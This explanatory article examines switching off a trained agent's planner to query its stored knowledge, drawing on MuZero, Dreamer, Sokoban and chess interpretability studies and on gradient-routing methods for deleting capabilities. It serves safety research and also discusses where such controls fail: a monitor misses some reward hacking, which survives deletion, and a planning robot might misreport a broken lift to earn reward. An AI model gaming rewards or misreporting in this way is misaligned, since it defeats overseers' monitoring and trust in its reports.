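# Querying Stored Knowledge in Trained Agents with Planning Switched Off

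## What does it mean to question an agent with its planning switched off?

An agent is a trained AI system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes. Many agents learn facts about their surroundings by prediction and learn what to pursue by reward. Questioning such an agent with its planning switched off means disabling whatever chooses actions for their results, leaving the factual part working, and querying what remains. The idea appeals to people who want an agent's knowledge but don't trust the agent to act. Whether it works depends on how the agent stores what it knows and how much of the information people want it has learned.

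### The parts of an agent

Suppose a delivery robot spends its first month driving around an office building without carrying anything. Before each move, its neural network predicts what the camera will show next. When the prediction is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. This is self-supervised learning, in which a network is trained to predict hidden or future parts of the data from the rest, without human labels. Nobody tells the robot where the lift is, but the network comes to encode the lift's position, the queue in front of it at noon and the fact that the kitchen door locks at six, because these help it predict the next picture.

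The result is a world model, the part of an agent (or the information in it) that predicts what follows from a situation and an action. It gives P(s′ | s, a), the probability of a next situation s′ given the present situation s and an action a. This formula doesn't rank outcomes as better or worse, so a crash into a glass door is predicted in the same way as an empty corridor.

In the second month the robot gets errands. Its engineers define a reward, say 100 points for a delivered parcel minus one point for every minute on the way. They then train it with reinforcement learning (RL), which makes actions more likely when they lead to reward. This typically gives the robot a policy, a value function, or both. The policy is a learned mapping from situations to actions, such as turning left at a particular junction. The value function is a learned estimate of how much future reward a situation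 or action will bring. For a situation s, the usual definition is V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], where E is the expected value, the r's are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number a little below one that makes later rewards count for less.

A robot with only a policy reacts without planning. Planning means imagining courses of action and choosing one by comparing their predicted outcomes. *General agents contain world models* (2025), a theoretical paper on whether capable agents have to learn world models, describes planning as using a world model and a goal to determine a policy.

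Suppose a robot is delivering a parcel to room 412 and can take the ramp or the lift. The ramp always takes 4 minutes. The lift takes 2 minutes when it is free and 6 when it is busy, and the world model gives a 70% chance that it is busy at noon. The expected time by lift is then 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 6 = 4.8 minutes, so the robot takes the ramp. At ten in the morning the chance of a busy lift is only 20%, so the expected time drops to 2.8 minutes and the robot takes the lift. The times and probabilities came from prediction, the preference for fewer minutes came from reward, and the planner compared the routes. (The planner may be a separate search program or a computation inside the network.) Without the planner, the times and probabilities are still there, and an engineer who could access them could do the sum by hand.

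### The proposal of 2022

The idea of deliberately switching off an agent's planning to question it comes from a debate about how interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, would make AI safer. In March 2022, Neel Nanda (2022) gave 19 answers in *A longlist of theories of impact for interpretability*. On 13 April, Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher later at the evaluation organisation METR, followed with *Another list of theories of impact for interpretability* on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI safety.

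Barnes listed seven uses of interpretability in rough order from most to least demanding. The first was microscope AI, the proposal to train a model and study what it has learned instead of putting it to work. The last, which Barnes named lobotomy, was to identify which parts of a model do which sort of cognition and extract only the parts that are less likely to be doing something dangerous. Barnes suggested that researchers could perhaps separate the "world model" bit from the "agency" bit and safely use the former. A crude map of the network would be enough for this, without decoding the knowledge piece by piece, provided that the network divides along those lines. Along with the name, Barnes offered a guess that lobotomy patients became passive and stayed fairly intelligent.

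The post drew a single comment, from Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on the algorithms of the brain. Byrnes disclaimed any real knowledge of lobotomy patients and labelled the comment speculation, but its main distinction does not depend on the patients. An adult who sees a rubber ball falling expects it to bounce, and on Byrnes's account the process that forms this expectation involves no RL. Byrnes compared figuring out a tricky question to getting something tricky done in the world, with thoughts in place of muscle movements. The thinker has to pick a line of thought, see whether it leads anywhere, and try another if it doesn't, which takes the same goal-directed planning and trial and error as a physical project. Disabling that machinery should therefore remove both abilities but leave the expectation about the ball intact.

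Byrnes used this to give Barnes a conditional answer. If an agent had learned in a brain-like way, through both RL and self-supervised learning, and had already acquired the relevant knowledge, then turning off the RL part would probably be a safe way to extract that knowledge. Byrnes worried that the danger comes earlier, while the agent is still finding things out. Neither Barnes nor Byrnes reported an experiment.

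"Turning off RL" can mean several things, but for Barnes's purpose it has to mean switching off the comparing and choosing that reward has shaped. Freezing the agent's weights doesn't do this. It ends RL, which is a way of training, but the agent can plan as well as before, and the delivery robot still compares lift and ramp. Cutting off the reward signal doesn't stop a trained agent from planning either. Byrnes points out in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, an update to a series of introductory posts, that MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that learns a model and searches with it, would produce random outputs forever if its reward were always zero. But that applies to a program that never had any reward to learn from. A trained robot keeps the effects of past reward in its policy and value function, so it goes on delivering parcels after the reward stops.

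Byrnes set language models aside in 2022 because a purely self-supervised one never had an RL system to turn off. That reason no longer applies to the leading models. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access* (2026) notes that developers now train reasoning language models first to predict text and then by RL on problems with checkable answers. Systems that combine the two kinds of learning are therefore in wide use, but whether RL gives them a planner is a separate question.

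### Recalling and working out

Byrnes's distinction is between recalling something and working it out, and it is easy to take this for a distinction between two kinds of question. An Alignment Forum essay on the thinking habits of language models, *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop*, has an example that shows why it is not. Asked for three plus negative five, a person may answer "negative two" from memory, or may recall the method and go through the steps. The question and the answer are the same both times. Which side a question falls on depends on what the agent has already stored, and stored knowledge here means what a trained agent can already predict or report, as opposed to what it could work out with further thought. For the delivery robot the division might look like this:

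| Question | What an answer takes | With the planner off |
|---|---|---|
| Which floor is the kitchen on? | One stored fact | Available |
| What comes into view after a left turn at the lift? | One prediction | Available |
| How long is the trip to room 412 by the ramp? | A chain of predictions along a given route | Available if something still runs the model step by step |
| Is the north corridor open today? | Joining two stored facts: it closes on Wednesdays, and today is Wednesday | Doubtful |
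| What is the quickest order for twelve deliveries? | A search among 479,001,600 possible orders | Missing, unless the robot has solved it before |
| What change to the building would halve delivery times? | Inventing options, then comparing them | Missing |

Psychologists have studied the kinds of thinking involved in the two hard cases, the ramp and the north corridor. *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (Lombrozo, 2024) reviews how people and AI systems reach new conclusions without new outside input. One way is simulation. For example, if three interlocking gears sit in a row and the left one turns clockwise, most people work out that the right one also turns clockwise by imagining the gears moving. Simulating the robot's trip up the ramp is similar. It takes many predictions but no comparison of alternatives, so it is not planning in the sense used here. But if the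 robot has to come up with good candidate routes itself, instead of simulating one that an engineer names, it needs its planner again.

The corridor example is modelled on one from Lombrozo, who describes knowing that today is Wednesday, and that a certain campus car park should be avoided on Wednesdays, without ever realising that one should avoid it today. Lombrozo's explanation is that information can be stored in a form that a given process cannot use until thinking converts it, much as it is harder to see whether a number is even in Roman numerals than in Arabic ones. So the claim that an agent "knows" something can mean that it holds the conclusion, or, much more weakly, that it holds only the information needed to reach it.

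Such conversion probably doesn't always need goal-directed planning. Byrnes's argument is strongest where there are very many possible next thoughts and most lead nowhere, as with the twelve deliveries. It is weak for the corridor, where a fixed routine could join the two facts, as could the person asking, once they had both. So the agent may still be able to do some of the reasoning without its planner, or the people questioning it may do it instead.

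Recalling a fact can take some reasoning. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access* reports that reasoning models are poorly tuned for recalling facts stored in their weights, and that training easily improves them. RL on a set of trivia questions raised recall on that set from 60.1% to 70.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Some of that gain could reflect familiarity with the set. Recall also rose on Natural Questions, which was not used in training, though only from 30.7% to 34.9%. So language models, at least, recall some stored facts more reliably when they reason better, and a model that has to answer immediately may appear to know less than it does.

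### Three conditions

Barnes's proposal works only if the agent stores its knowledge apart from its planner, people can read that knowledge, and reading it is safe and useful.

Engineers can meet the first condition by training the robot's world model as one network and writing the search over routes as a separate program, which they can later delete. When an agent learns everything in a single network, its knowledge and planner may not be separate. *General agents contain world models* cites mounting evidence that agents trained without an explicit world model may learn an implicit one, and may even learn to plan, which would put knowledge and planner in the same weights. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025), a position paper, calls for deliberately disentangling knowledge from reasoning in AI models. This is an opinion about design rather than a measurement, but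 the proposal would have little point if ordinary training already separated them.

Byrnes's own picture of the brain fits awkwardly with the idea of switching off planning while keeping knowledge. As Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises it, one learning subsystem develops the model of the world, generates plans and predicts how well they will work, and a second subsystem steers it. The natural way to divide such a brain is to separate the learning subsystem from the steering one, but this would remove the source of motivation and leave planning intact alongside the knowledge.

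As to the second condition, a learned world model comes without labels. The robot's weights encode the fact that the lift is slow at noon, but nothing in them identifies that fact. Byrnes, in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, gives four reasons not to rely on interpretability for brain-like systems. First, some entries may be impossible to describe, like the thousands of unspoken habits of a charismatic salesperson. Second, there may be millions of entries, each needing careful study. Third, the system keeps learning, so its contents change while people study them. Fourth, a developer who keeps pausing the system for inspection may lose out to a careless competitor. Freezing the agent removes the third problem, though its knowledge then goes out of date, and leaves the first two unsolved. Barnes's version partly avoids those two because the remaining parts could still run.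 Engineers could give the robot's world model a situation and an action and look at the picture it predicts, which works for questions that such a picture can answer.

The third condition requires answers to be both safe and useful, and these demands conflict. The hope is that a prediction made without planning is safe because it serves no purpose of the agent's. A robot with a working planner might report a broken lift because such reports had led to shorter routes and more reward in the past. A world model on its own has no goal for its answer to serve, although the answer can still be wrong, and people can misuse a correct one. To be useful, the answer must already be stored, and Lombrozo gives a general reason to expect that it often won't be. The implications of what a mind believes are endless, its memory and time are limited, and it cannot foresee what it will need, so it stores some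 conclusions and works out the rest on demand. Lombrozo expects artificial minds to do less of this working out if they have outgrown such limits or work in a narrow domain. A robot confined to one building with 200 rooms could store the best route for each of the 39,800 ordered pairs of rooms, and could then look up any of these routes without its planner. Nobody can list the needed answers in advance for medical research, because the answers people most want are to questions that no one has yet thought to ask.

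## Where does planning sit in an agent, and how can it be switched off?

How hard it is to switch off a planner depends on whether engineers wrote it as a separate program or training produced it inside the network. The designs below are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest.

### A separate search: MuZero

DeepMind's MuZero plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level without knowing the rules in advance. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues built it from three learned functions and a search program (*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, 2019).

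The representation function h is an encoder that turns the observations so far, o₁ to oₜ, into a list of numbers called a hidden state: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ). The dynamics function g is the world model. It takes a hidden state and a candidate move, and outputs the expected reward and the next hidden state: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ). The prediction function f takes a hidden state and outputs a policy, here a probability for each possible move, and a value: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ).

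The planner is a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of imagined moves from the present position. Each round, or simulation, goes like this:

1. The search starts at the present hidden state and follows moves down the tree. It favours moves that the policy rates as likely, moves that have led to good values so far, and moves that it has seldom tried.
2. On reaching a move that is not yet in the tree, it runs g to get the reward and the new hidden state, then f to get the policy and value there.
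3. It passes the value back up the path and updates the average for every move along the way.

After 800 simulations in a board game, or 50 in an Atari game, the program counts how many began with each possible move. It then picks a move with probability proportional to its count.

Suppose the policy gives move A 70% and move B 30%, but A leads to a bad position four moves later. The search might then send 200 of its 800 simulations through A and 600 through B, so MuZero plays B with a probability of 75%. Training uses the same counts as a target, adjusting the network so that in similar positions the policy starts out nearer to 25% for A and 75% for B. Over a million training steps, the policy accumulates the results of many searches.

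Training also pushes the predicted rewards and values towards what happened in the game, but it never requires the hidden state to reproduce the board. The model needs only value equivalence. Two world models are value equivalent if they give the same value estimates, even if they predict different events.

Engineers switch the search off by taking the move straight from the first policy, p⁰. Schrittwieser and colleagues tried this on Atari games and found that MuZero still played well, which they took as a sign that the policy had internalised the benefits of search. All three functions remain, so engineers can still feed g any moves they like, but it returns rewards and hidden states, not pictures of a board.

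Counting function runs shows whether the search has stopped. A move chosen from p⁰ takes one run of h, one of f and none of g. But the count doesn't show what happens inside h and f, and a chess network with similar training does some looking ahead internally.

### Planning during training: Dreamer

Dreamer, a family of agents that Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2019, also learns a world model but uses it at a different time. An encoder compresses each camera or game image into a compact state. A recurrent network predicts the next state from the current one and an action. Decoders reconstruct images and predict rewards from these states. All of these networks learn from recorded experience by reducing prediction errors.

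Dreamer then learns its behaviour in imagination. Starting from a recorded situation, the policy (the "actor") picks an action, the world model predicts the next state and its reward, and the actor picks again, typically for 15 steps. The value function (the "critic") estimates the reward that would follow the last step. Training makes the actor more likely to choose actions that led to high imagined reward. In the real game, the agent tracks the current state and the actor picks an action without imagining alternatives.

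Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use the word "planning" only for what an agent does at decision time, not for the use of a model during training. By that usage, a trained Dreamer agent has no planner to switch off. The lack of a planner isn't enough for Barnes's purpose, though, because the actor still pursues reward and learned its habits from thousands of imagined comparisons. Engineers who want only the knowledge therefore have to discard both the actor and the critic.

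That leaves a working simulator. For the delivery robot, an engineer could start from a picture of the lobby, enter the steering commands for the ramp, and watch the predicted pictures. The check is easy here because no remaining part of the system outputs actions, so every action in a query comes from the person asking.

Reward has still shaped the world model. Its compact states were trained to predict rewards as well as images, so they may keep more detail about things that affect reward. The actor also collected much of the training data, so the data covers most of the places the actor tended to visit and little of the rest.

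### Optimising actions over a self-supervised model

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed an architecture in 2022 that plans at decision time by optimisation. A perception module encodes the present situation. A world model, trained by self-supervised learning, predicts an encoding of the next situation for a given action. A cost module scores predicted situations. Engineers hard-wire one part of this module, and the other is a learned critic that estimates future cost. The planner searches for the actions a₁, …, a_T that minimise the total cost C(s₁) + … + C(s_T), where the world model predicts each situation sₜ from the previous one and the action aₜ.

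When actions are continuous, like steering angles, the planner can repeatedly adjust a rough plan instead of searching a tree. Each time, it calculates how a small change to each action would affect the plan's total score, then adjusts the whole sequence to improve it. A robot whose first plan clips a door frame would turn a little earlier with each adjustment until the predicted collision disappeared. It would then carry out the first action or two and plan again. V-JEPA 2, a video model that Meta released in 2025, supports a version of this for robot arms. An engineer supplies a picture of the goal. The planner samples many action sequences, keeps those whose predicted encodings are closest to the goal's encoding, and samples new sequences near those.

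In LeCun's design, switching off planning means not running the optimiser. Planning is more cleanly separated from the world model than in MuZero or Dreamer, because the world model learns from prediction alone. The design also includes a fast policy that learns to imitate the optimiser's results, so that the agent can handle familiar tasks without planning. Engineers need to remove this policy too, because otherwise the agent can keep acting on old plans.

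Engineers can check that planning is off by confirming that nothing in the system scores action sequences. This is a check on the software around the model, and a few lines of code would restore the planner. People querying the model could even restore planning by accident, for example by having it predict the outcomes of 1,000 routes and keeping the best one, which is the search the optimiser would have done.

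### Planning that training put inside the network

The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied is a recurrent neural network, of a type called DRC, that learned from reward alone. It has no search program, and nobody trained any part of it to predict the next board. In Sokoban, the player walks around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push against a wall can make a level unsolvable. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the 8×8 grid.

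Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They first looked for two concepts, the direction from which the agent will next step onto a given square and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Each has five values: up, down, left, right and never. They trained decoders, small separate models that read a given piece of information from an agent's internal state. A decoder with only 160 parameters, given the 32 numbers for one square, recovered both concepts far better than similar decoders given only the raw board.

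The directions decoded across the whole board form routes from boxes to targets. The network builds several routes at once, extending them forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels it first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the decoded plans became steadily more accurate at predicting its later actions.

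To test whether the agent acts on these plans, the researchers edited them. They built levels with a short and a long route to success, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the decoder's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a direction pattern at the start of the long one. When they edited the agent's path, it took the long route in 94.6%, 90.1% or 98.8% of levels, depending on the layer. For edits to a box's path, the figures were 56.2%, 72.7% and 80.6%. Random patterns of similar size succeeded about 30% of the time, except for box edits in the third layer, where they succeeded 4.1% of the time.

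These edits gave the agent a different plan, which it then carried out. They are good evidence of where the plans are, but they didn't stop the agent from planning.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues came closer to doing that in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). They examined a separately trained agent of the same type and labelled its 96 channels by hand. A channel is one of the numbers the network stores for every square of the grid. In 59 of them, which they called "path channels", a high number on a square means that a box or the agent will move from there in a certain direction. They then erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute them from the latest view of the board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels in the same way lowered it by 10.5%. To rule out the number of channels as the reason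 for the difference, they also erased 37 random path channels, which lowered it by 41.3%.

This erased the agent's memory of its plan, but the network could still start a new plan at every step. So the experiment weakened the planner without removing it, and the levels the agent still solved don't show what it can do without planning.

Full removal would run into another problem, because the agent's plans, preferences and knowledge of consequences overlap in the same few channels. Plans grow through small grids of weights called kernels. The kernel for moving right, for example, passes activity from one square to the square on its right, which is also where a box ends up after a push to the right. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the kernels hold part of a learned transition model, which is the agent's knowledge of what its actions do. Walls and other obstacles put negative numbers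 into the path channels, and the kernels carry these back along the route until the bad stretch disappears. The researchers think this resembles a value function.

Deleting the kernels would probably leave the agent knowing where the boxes and targets are, since eight other channels mostly hold those locations. But it would remove at least some of the agent's knowledge of what happens when it pushes a box, which is a serious loss for someone who wants to question the agent.

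### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine, normally combines a neural network with a tree search like MuZero's. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network alone, without the tree search. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version of it doesn't. In each puzzle, the player has one winning first move, the opponent replies, and the player then makes the third move of the sequence.

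The network stores information separately for each square of the board. The researchers replaced the information on one square with information from a slightly altered position. When they did this to the third move's landing square, the network's preference for the correct first move fell sharply, with drops as large as from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among unrelated squares was much smaller. They also found an attention head, a component that moves information between squares, which often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting a single number in this head to zero had a larger effect than setting all the other 4,095 to zero. A decoder identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a decoder on a network with random weights.

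The team didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play, which planning requires. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested this on 609 puzzles that offer an alternative line. Disturbing the squares of one line often made the network switch to the other. Cruz also found faint traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh. The evidence for comparison is weaker than the evidence for look-ahead, but together they suggest that the network does some planning within a single pass.

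MuZero's policy, like Leela's, learned to match the visit counts of a search. These studies didn't examine MuZero's network, but its engineers can't assume that switching off search also removes look-ahead.

Cruz's results suggest that the look-ahead can't be removed by cutting out a single part. The head that Jenner and colleagues identified matters a great deal when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the third move lands on a different square. It matters much less in other kinds of position, and in some kinds no single head has a strong effect.

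It is also hard to tell whether an attempt to switch planning off has worked, because an agent that fails puzzles requiring look-ahead may still be planning, with the result suppressed at the last stage. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's network has the right move at an intermediate layer but outputs a different one. The signs of look-ahead were all present in these puzzles, though somewhat weaker, and the late layers had overridden the result in favour of safer-looking moves. When the researchers reduced the weight that the network gives to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

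Tests on the inside of the network are better, but they can also miss a plan if the decoder is poor. In the Sokoban agent, edits based on decoders for the agent's own movements changed its next action as intended only 20.7% of the time, while edits to the channels that Taufeeque and colleagues had identified by hand did so 53.2% of the time. Evidence that planning is off would be more convincing if extra thinking time no longer helped, decoders did no better than on a random network, and edits to the supposed plan changed nothing.

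| Agent | What engineers remove | What remains | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Tree search | Encoder, dynamics function, policy and value function | The dynamics function never runs while the agent acts; tests for look-ahead inside the network |
| Dreamer | Actor and critic | Encoder, world model, picture and reward decoders | Every action comes from the person asking |
| LeCun's design | Optimiser and the policy that imitates it | Encoder, world model, cost module | Nothing scores action sequences |
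| Sokoban agent | No separate part; the path channels and their kernels come closest | Probably object locations, but only some knowledge of how boxes move | Extra thinking time, decoders and edits all stop having an effect |
| Leela's policy network | No separate part; the heads involved vary with the position | Unknown | Decoders and edits; wrong moves are not enough |

### Training a network so that part of it can be deleted

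If ordinary training mixes planning with knowledge, engineers could change the training so that planning ends up in a known part of the agent. Removing capabilities after training has worked poorly, at least for capabilities other than planning. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tested methods for deleting factual recall and code execution from trained language models. The deletion had to work after an evaluation flagged the capability, resist attempts to restore it, and leave other skills intact. None of the methods met all three requirements.

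Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a way to confine what a network learns from certain examples to a chosen region during training. Normally, after each batch of examples, the training procedure calculates how the error would change with each weight and adjusts all the weights to reduce it. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments, depending on the example. In its simplest form, a weight w changes by −η · m · ∂L/∂w, where L is the error, η is the step size, and m is a mask that is 1 if this kind of example may change the weight and 0 if not. For instance, engineers might let texts about viruses change only one region of the network, and later set that region to zero.

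One of their experiments trained an RL agent to move around a 5×5 grid with two destinations, a diamond and a ghost. Its policy network had a module for each. When a supervisor could see which destination the agent had reached, only the matching module learned from that attempt. After training, the researchers could turn off the ghost module and the agent headed for the diamond. With only 5% of the destinations visible to the supervisor, the agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much supervision. The experiment shows how to remove one destination, but the agent still pursued the other, so it doesn't show how to remove planning.

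Deletion can also damage what engineers want to keep. In a language model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to a small region and then deleted it. The error rose more on ordinary text (by 1.939) than on virology text (by 1.687). They repaired the model with 32 steps of training on ordinary text, then tried to bring the virology back by training on two examples. After both steps, the error was only 0.032 above its original level on ordinary text and 0.182 above it on virology text. An agent without its planner might need similar repairs, and engineers would have to make sure the repairs didn't teach it to plan again.

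Later versions reduced the damage. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and confined its knowledge of biology to one part. They also switched that part off while the model learned from selected texts on other subjects, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. The method slowed general training by 6%. After they deleted the biology part, the model needed 92 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of biology text to relearn the subject, compared with 13 million after a standard method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model. A model that had never seen the biology articles, or those in neighbouring fields, also needed 92 million, which suggests that the knowledge was mostly removed rather than just hidden.

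*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a method that gives each sensitive subject its own small module, and tests it on models with up to 5 billion parameters. Each model's score reflects how much training an ordinary model would need to predict equally well. In a test on children's stories, with four topics in removable modules, the shared part of the model scored 0.94 on the other topics, compared with 0.96 for models trained without the removed stories. With up to 20 removable topics, it scored around 0.88. Anthropic, which took part in the work, calls the results preliminary and has not used GRAM in its production models.

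The model still scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines after its module for them was deleted. A model that had never read such stories scored 0.65, presumably because a model can learn most of what it needs to predict them from stories on other topics. Planning helps with far more tasks than knowledge of deadline stories does, so it is likely to be harder to keep out of the rest of a network.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many subnetworks. The router steers hazardous material to chosen subnetworks, which the developer removes before releasing the model. It keeps doing so during later training so that the hazardous knowledge doesn't spread to the parts that remain.

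Of these methods, the one in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) is the most similar to removing a planner. It is designed to remove reward hacking, which is collecting reward in ways the designers didn't intend. The network has two sets of added weights, and the developer deletes one of them before use. When a monitor flags an attempt as reward hacking, only the deletable set learns from it. Unflagged attempts update both sets, even if they involve reward hacking that the monitor missed. The deletable set can therefore learn useful skills, which the model loses when the set is deleted, and some reward hacking can survive the deletion.

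All these methods need a way to tell which examples belong in the removable part. For virology a list of words was enough, and for cheating a monitor can catch some cases. Planning is harder to label, because an agent like the Sokoban player may use it to some extent in almost every move. Engineers could instead sort by the type of training signal, so that prediction errors update one region and rewards update another. Dreamer's separate networks already come fairly close to this.

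The Sokoban and chess studies each point to a weakness in that plan. The Sokoban agent learned part of its world model from reward alone, so deleting everything that reward had shaped would also delete some knowledge. According to Jenner and colleagues, Leela's network was trained by supervised learning on the searches of an earlier model. Much of its training consisted of predicting what a planner would choose, and it learned to look ahead. A world model that learns to predict people or machines that plan could acquire a planner in the same way, in the region that engineers meant to keep.

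## What can an agent still do without its planner?

MuZero's tree search is a separate program, so engineers can train the agent with it, switch it off and measure what the agent can still do. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) reports this test on eight tasks. Five were games: Ms. Pacman and Hero from Atari, Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and Minipacman, a small maze game that generates a new maze each time. The other three were control problems with simulated bodies: swinging a two-part pendulum upright (Acrobot), making a cheetah run and making a humanoid stand.

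### Taking the search out of MuZero

MuZero uses search in three ways. During training, search produces the move probabilities that the policy learns to match. It also picks the agent's moves, which determine the situations the agent learns from. After training, it picks the moves in the test. Hamrick and colleagues trained variants that use search for only some of these purposes, and scored each on a scale where an untrained policy gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%.

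| Variant | Targets for the policy | Moves in training | Moves at test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One step of look-ahead | Policy | Policy | 46.7% |
| Learn | Full search | Policy | Policy | 68.5% |
| Data | One step of look-ahead | Full search | Policy | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | Full search | Full search | Policy | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | Full search | Full search | Full search | 100% |

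Learn+Data is full MuZero with its planner switched off after training, and it kept 90.3% of the score. The One-Step agent also acted from its policy alone, but it had trained with almost no planning and reached only 46.7%. Most of the benefit of planning had therefore reached the policy before the test began. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the One-Step agent's world model also learned to predict only one step ahead instead of five.)

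The median hides large differences between tasks:

| Task | With search | Without search | Score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 29,917 points | 29,970 points | 100.3% |
| Minipacman | 310 points | 300 points | 96.8% |
| Cheetah | 886 points | 840 points | 94.8% |
| Ms. Pacman | 45,347 points | 41,960 points | 92.5% |
| Sokoban | 97% of levels | 85% of levels | 88.1% |
| Humanoid | 788 points | 692 points | 87.7% |
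| 9×9 Go | 72% of games | 40% of games | 55.5% |
| Acrobot | 620 points | 203 points | 32.6% |

Hamrick and colleagues concluded that only Acrobot and Go gained strongly from search at test time. In Sokoban, the share of unsolved levels rose from 3% to 15% without search, although the loss looks mild on their scale, at 88.1%. The rise in unsolved levels would matter more to someone who wants the answer to a hard level.

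Extra search did not reliably help either. In a second test, on every task except Go, full MuZero beat agents without search by 7.4 percentage points. With 625 simulations per move, the median score fell 4.7 points below that of ordinary MuZero, possibly because errors in the world model build up over long imagined sequences.

The team also tested whether planning matters more in unfamiliar surroundings, where the policy can't rely on learned responses. They trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and put them in new ones. Search with the learned world model helped very slightly. Search with a perfect simulator helped somewhat more, but the agents still did far worse than agents trained directly on the new mazes. Without a good policy or value function to guide it, the search explored the wrong moves.

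MuZero's world model only has to be value-equivalent to the environment, so it doesn't have to predict observations. The researchers repeated part of the experiment on five tasks with a model that also learned to predict them, and the overall pattern held. But each agent learned only one task, and most of the tasks were predictable and fully visible, so the 90.3% figure may not hold for agents that learn several tasks or for environments that are less predictable or only partly visible.

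### Why another test found a larger loss

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 20 to 30 MuZero agents on each of three games: Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), Lunar Lander and Atari Breakout. They saved the agents at intervals and compared their play with and without search. Throughout training, the agents played substantially better with search than with the policy alone.

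Both teams found that search usually helps, but they disagree about how much. He and colleagues suggest that the policies in the earlier study may already have converged on the best play, leaving search little to correct. That fits Hero, where search added nothing, but not Go or Acrobot. The two studies also share no games, and Hamrick and colleagues found that the benefit varies greatly from task to task.

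Some of the loss may come from how moves were chosen rather than from the lack of planning. In both studies, the bare policy sampled moves in proportion to their probabilities instead of always taking the likeliest one. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) gives an example from chess, a position where only one of 24 legal moves is checkmate. The network assigns that move a probability of 68.7% and assigns 26.6% to a check that doesn't mate. Always taking the likeliest move finds the mate, but sampling misses it almost a third of the time. Sampling would hurt a policy more if its probabilities were still spread over several moves, which could make the gap look larger in less fully trained agents.

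Search also uses the value function, which the policy alone does not. When He and colleagues replaced the value function's estimates with random playouts in the learned world model, search no longer outperformed the policy in Breakout. Search's advantage in that game probably came from the value function, which stays in the agent when search is off.

### How planning gets into the policy

So much ability survives because training copies the results of planning into the policy. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), set out the method for AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program with the rules of Go built in. After each search, training adjusts the network to reduce

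l = (z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

Here z is the result of the game (+1 or −1) and v is the result the network predicted. For each move a, π(a) is the probability the search gave it and p(a) is the probability the policy gave it. The last term keeps the weights θ small. The middle term trains the policy to copy the search, because for a given search result it is smallest when the policy's probabilities equal the search's. In the earlier MuZero example, the policy gave two moves 70% and 30%, and the search gave them 25% and 75%. The middle term falls from 0.99 to 0.56 once the policy matches the search.

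The next search starts from the better policy and produces a better target. Silver and colleagues therefore describe search as a "policy improvement operator". Each round can be shallow because it builds on earlier rounds. In their MuZero experiments, Hamrick and colleagues got reasonable policies from searches only two moves deep, even in Sokoban and Go.

The policy can also benefit from planning without copying the planner, by learning from the situations that the planner's moves lead to. Which route works depends on the task. In Sokoban, the Data agent, which trained on moves chosen by search but had only one-step targets, scored 0%, while the Learn agent scored 69.4%. In Acrobot, the Data agent scored 27.7% and the Learn agent about 0%.

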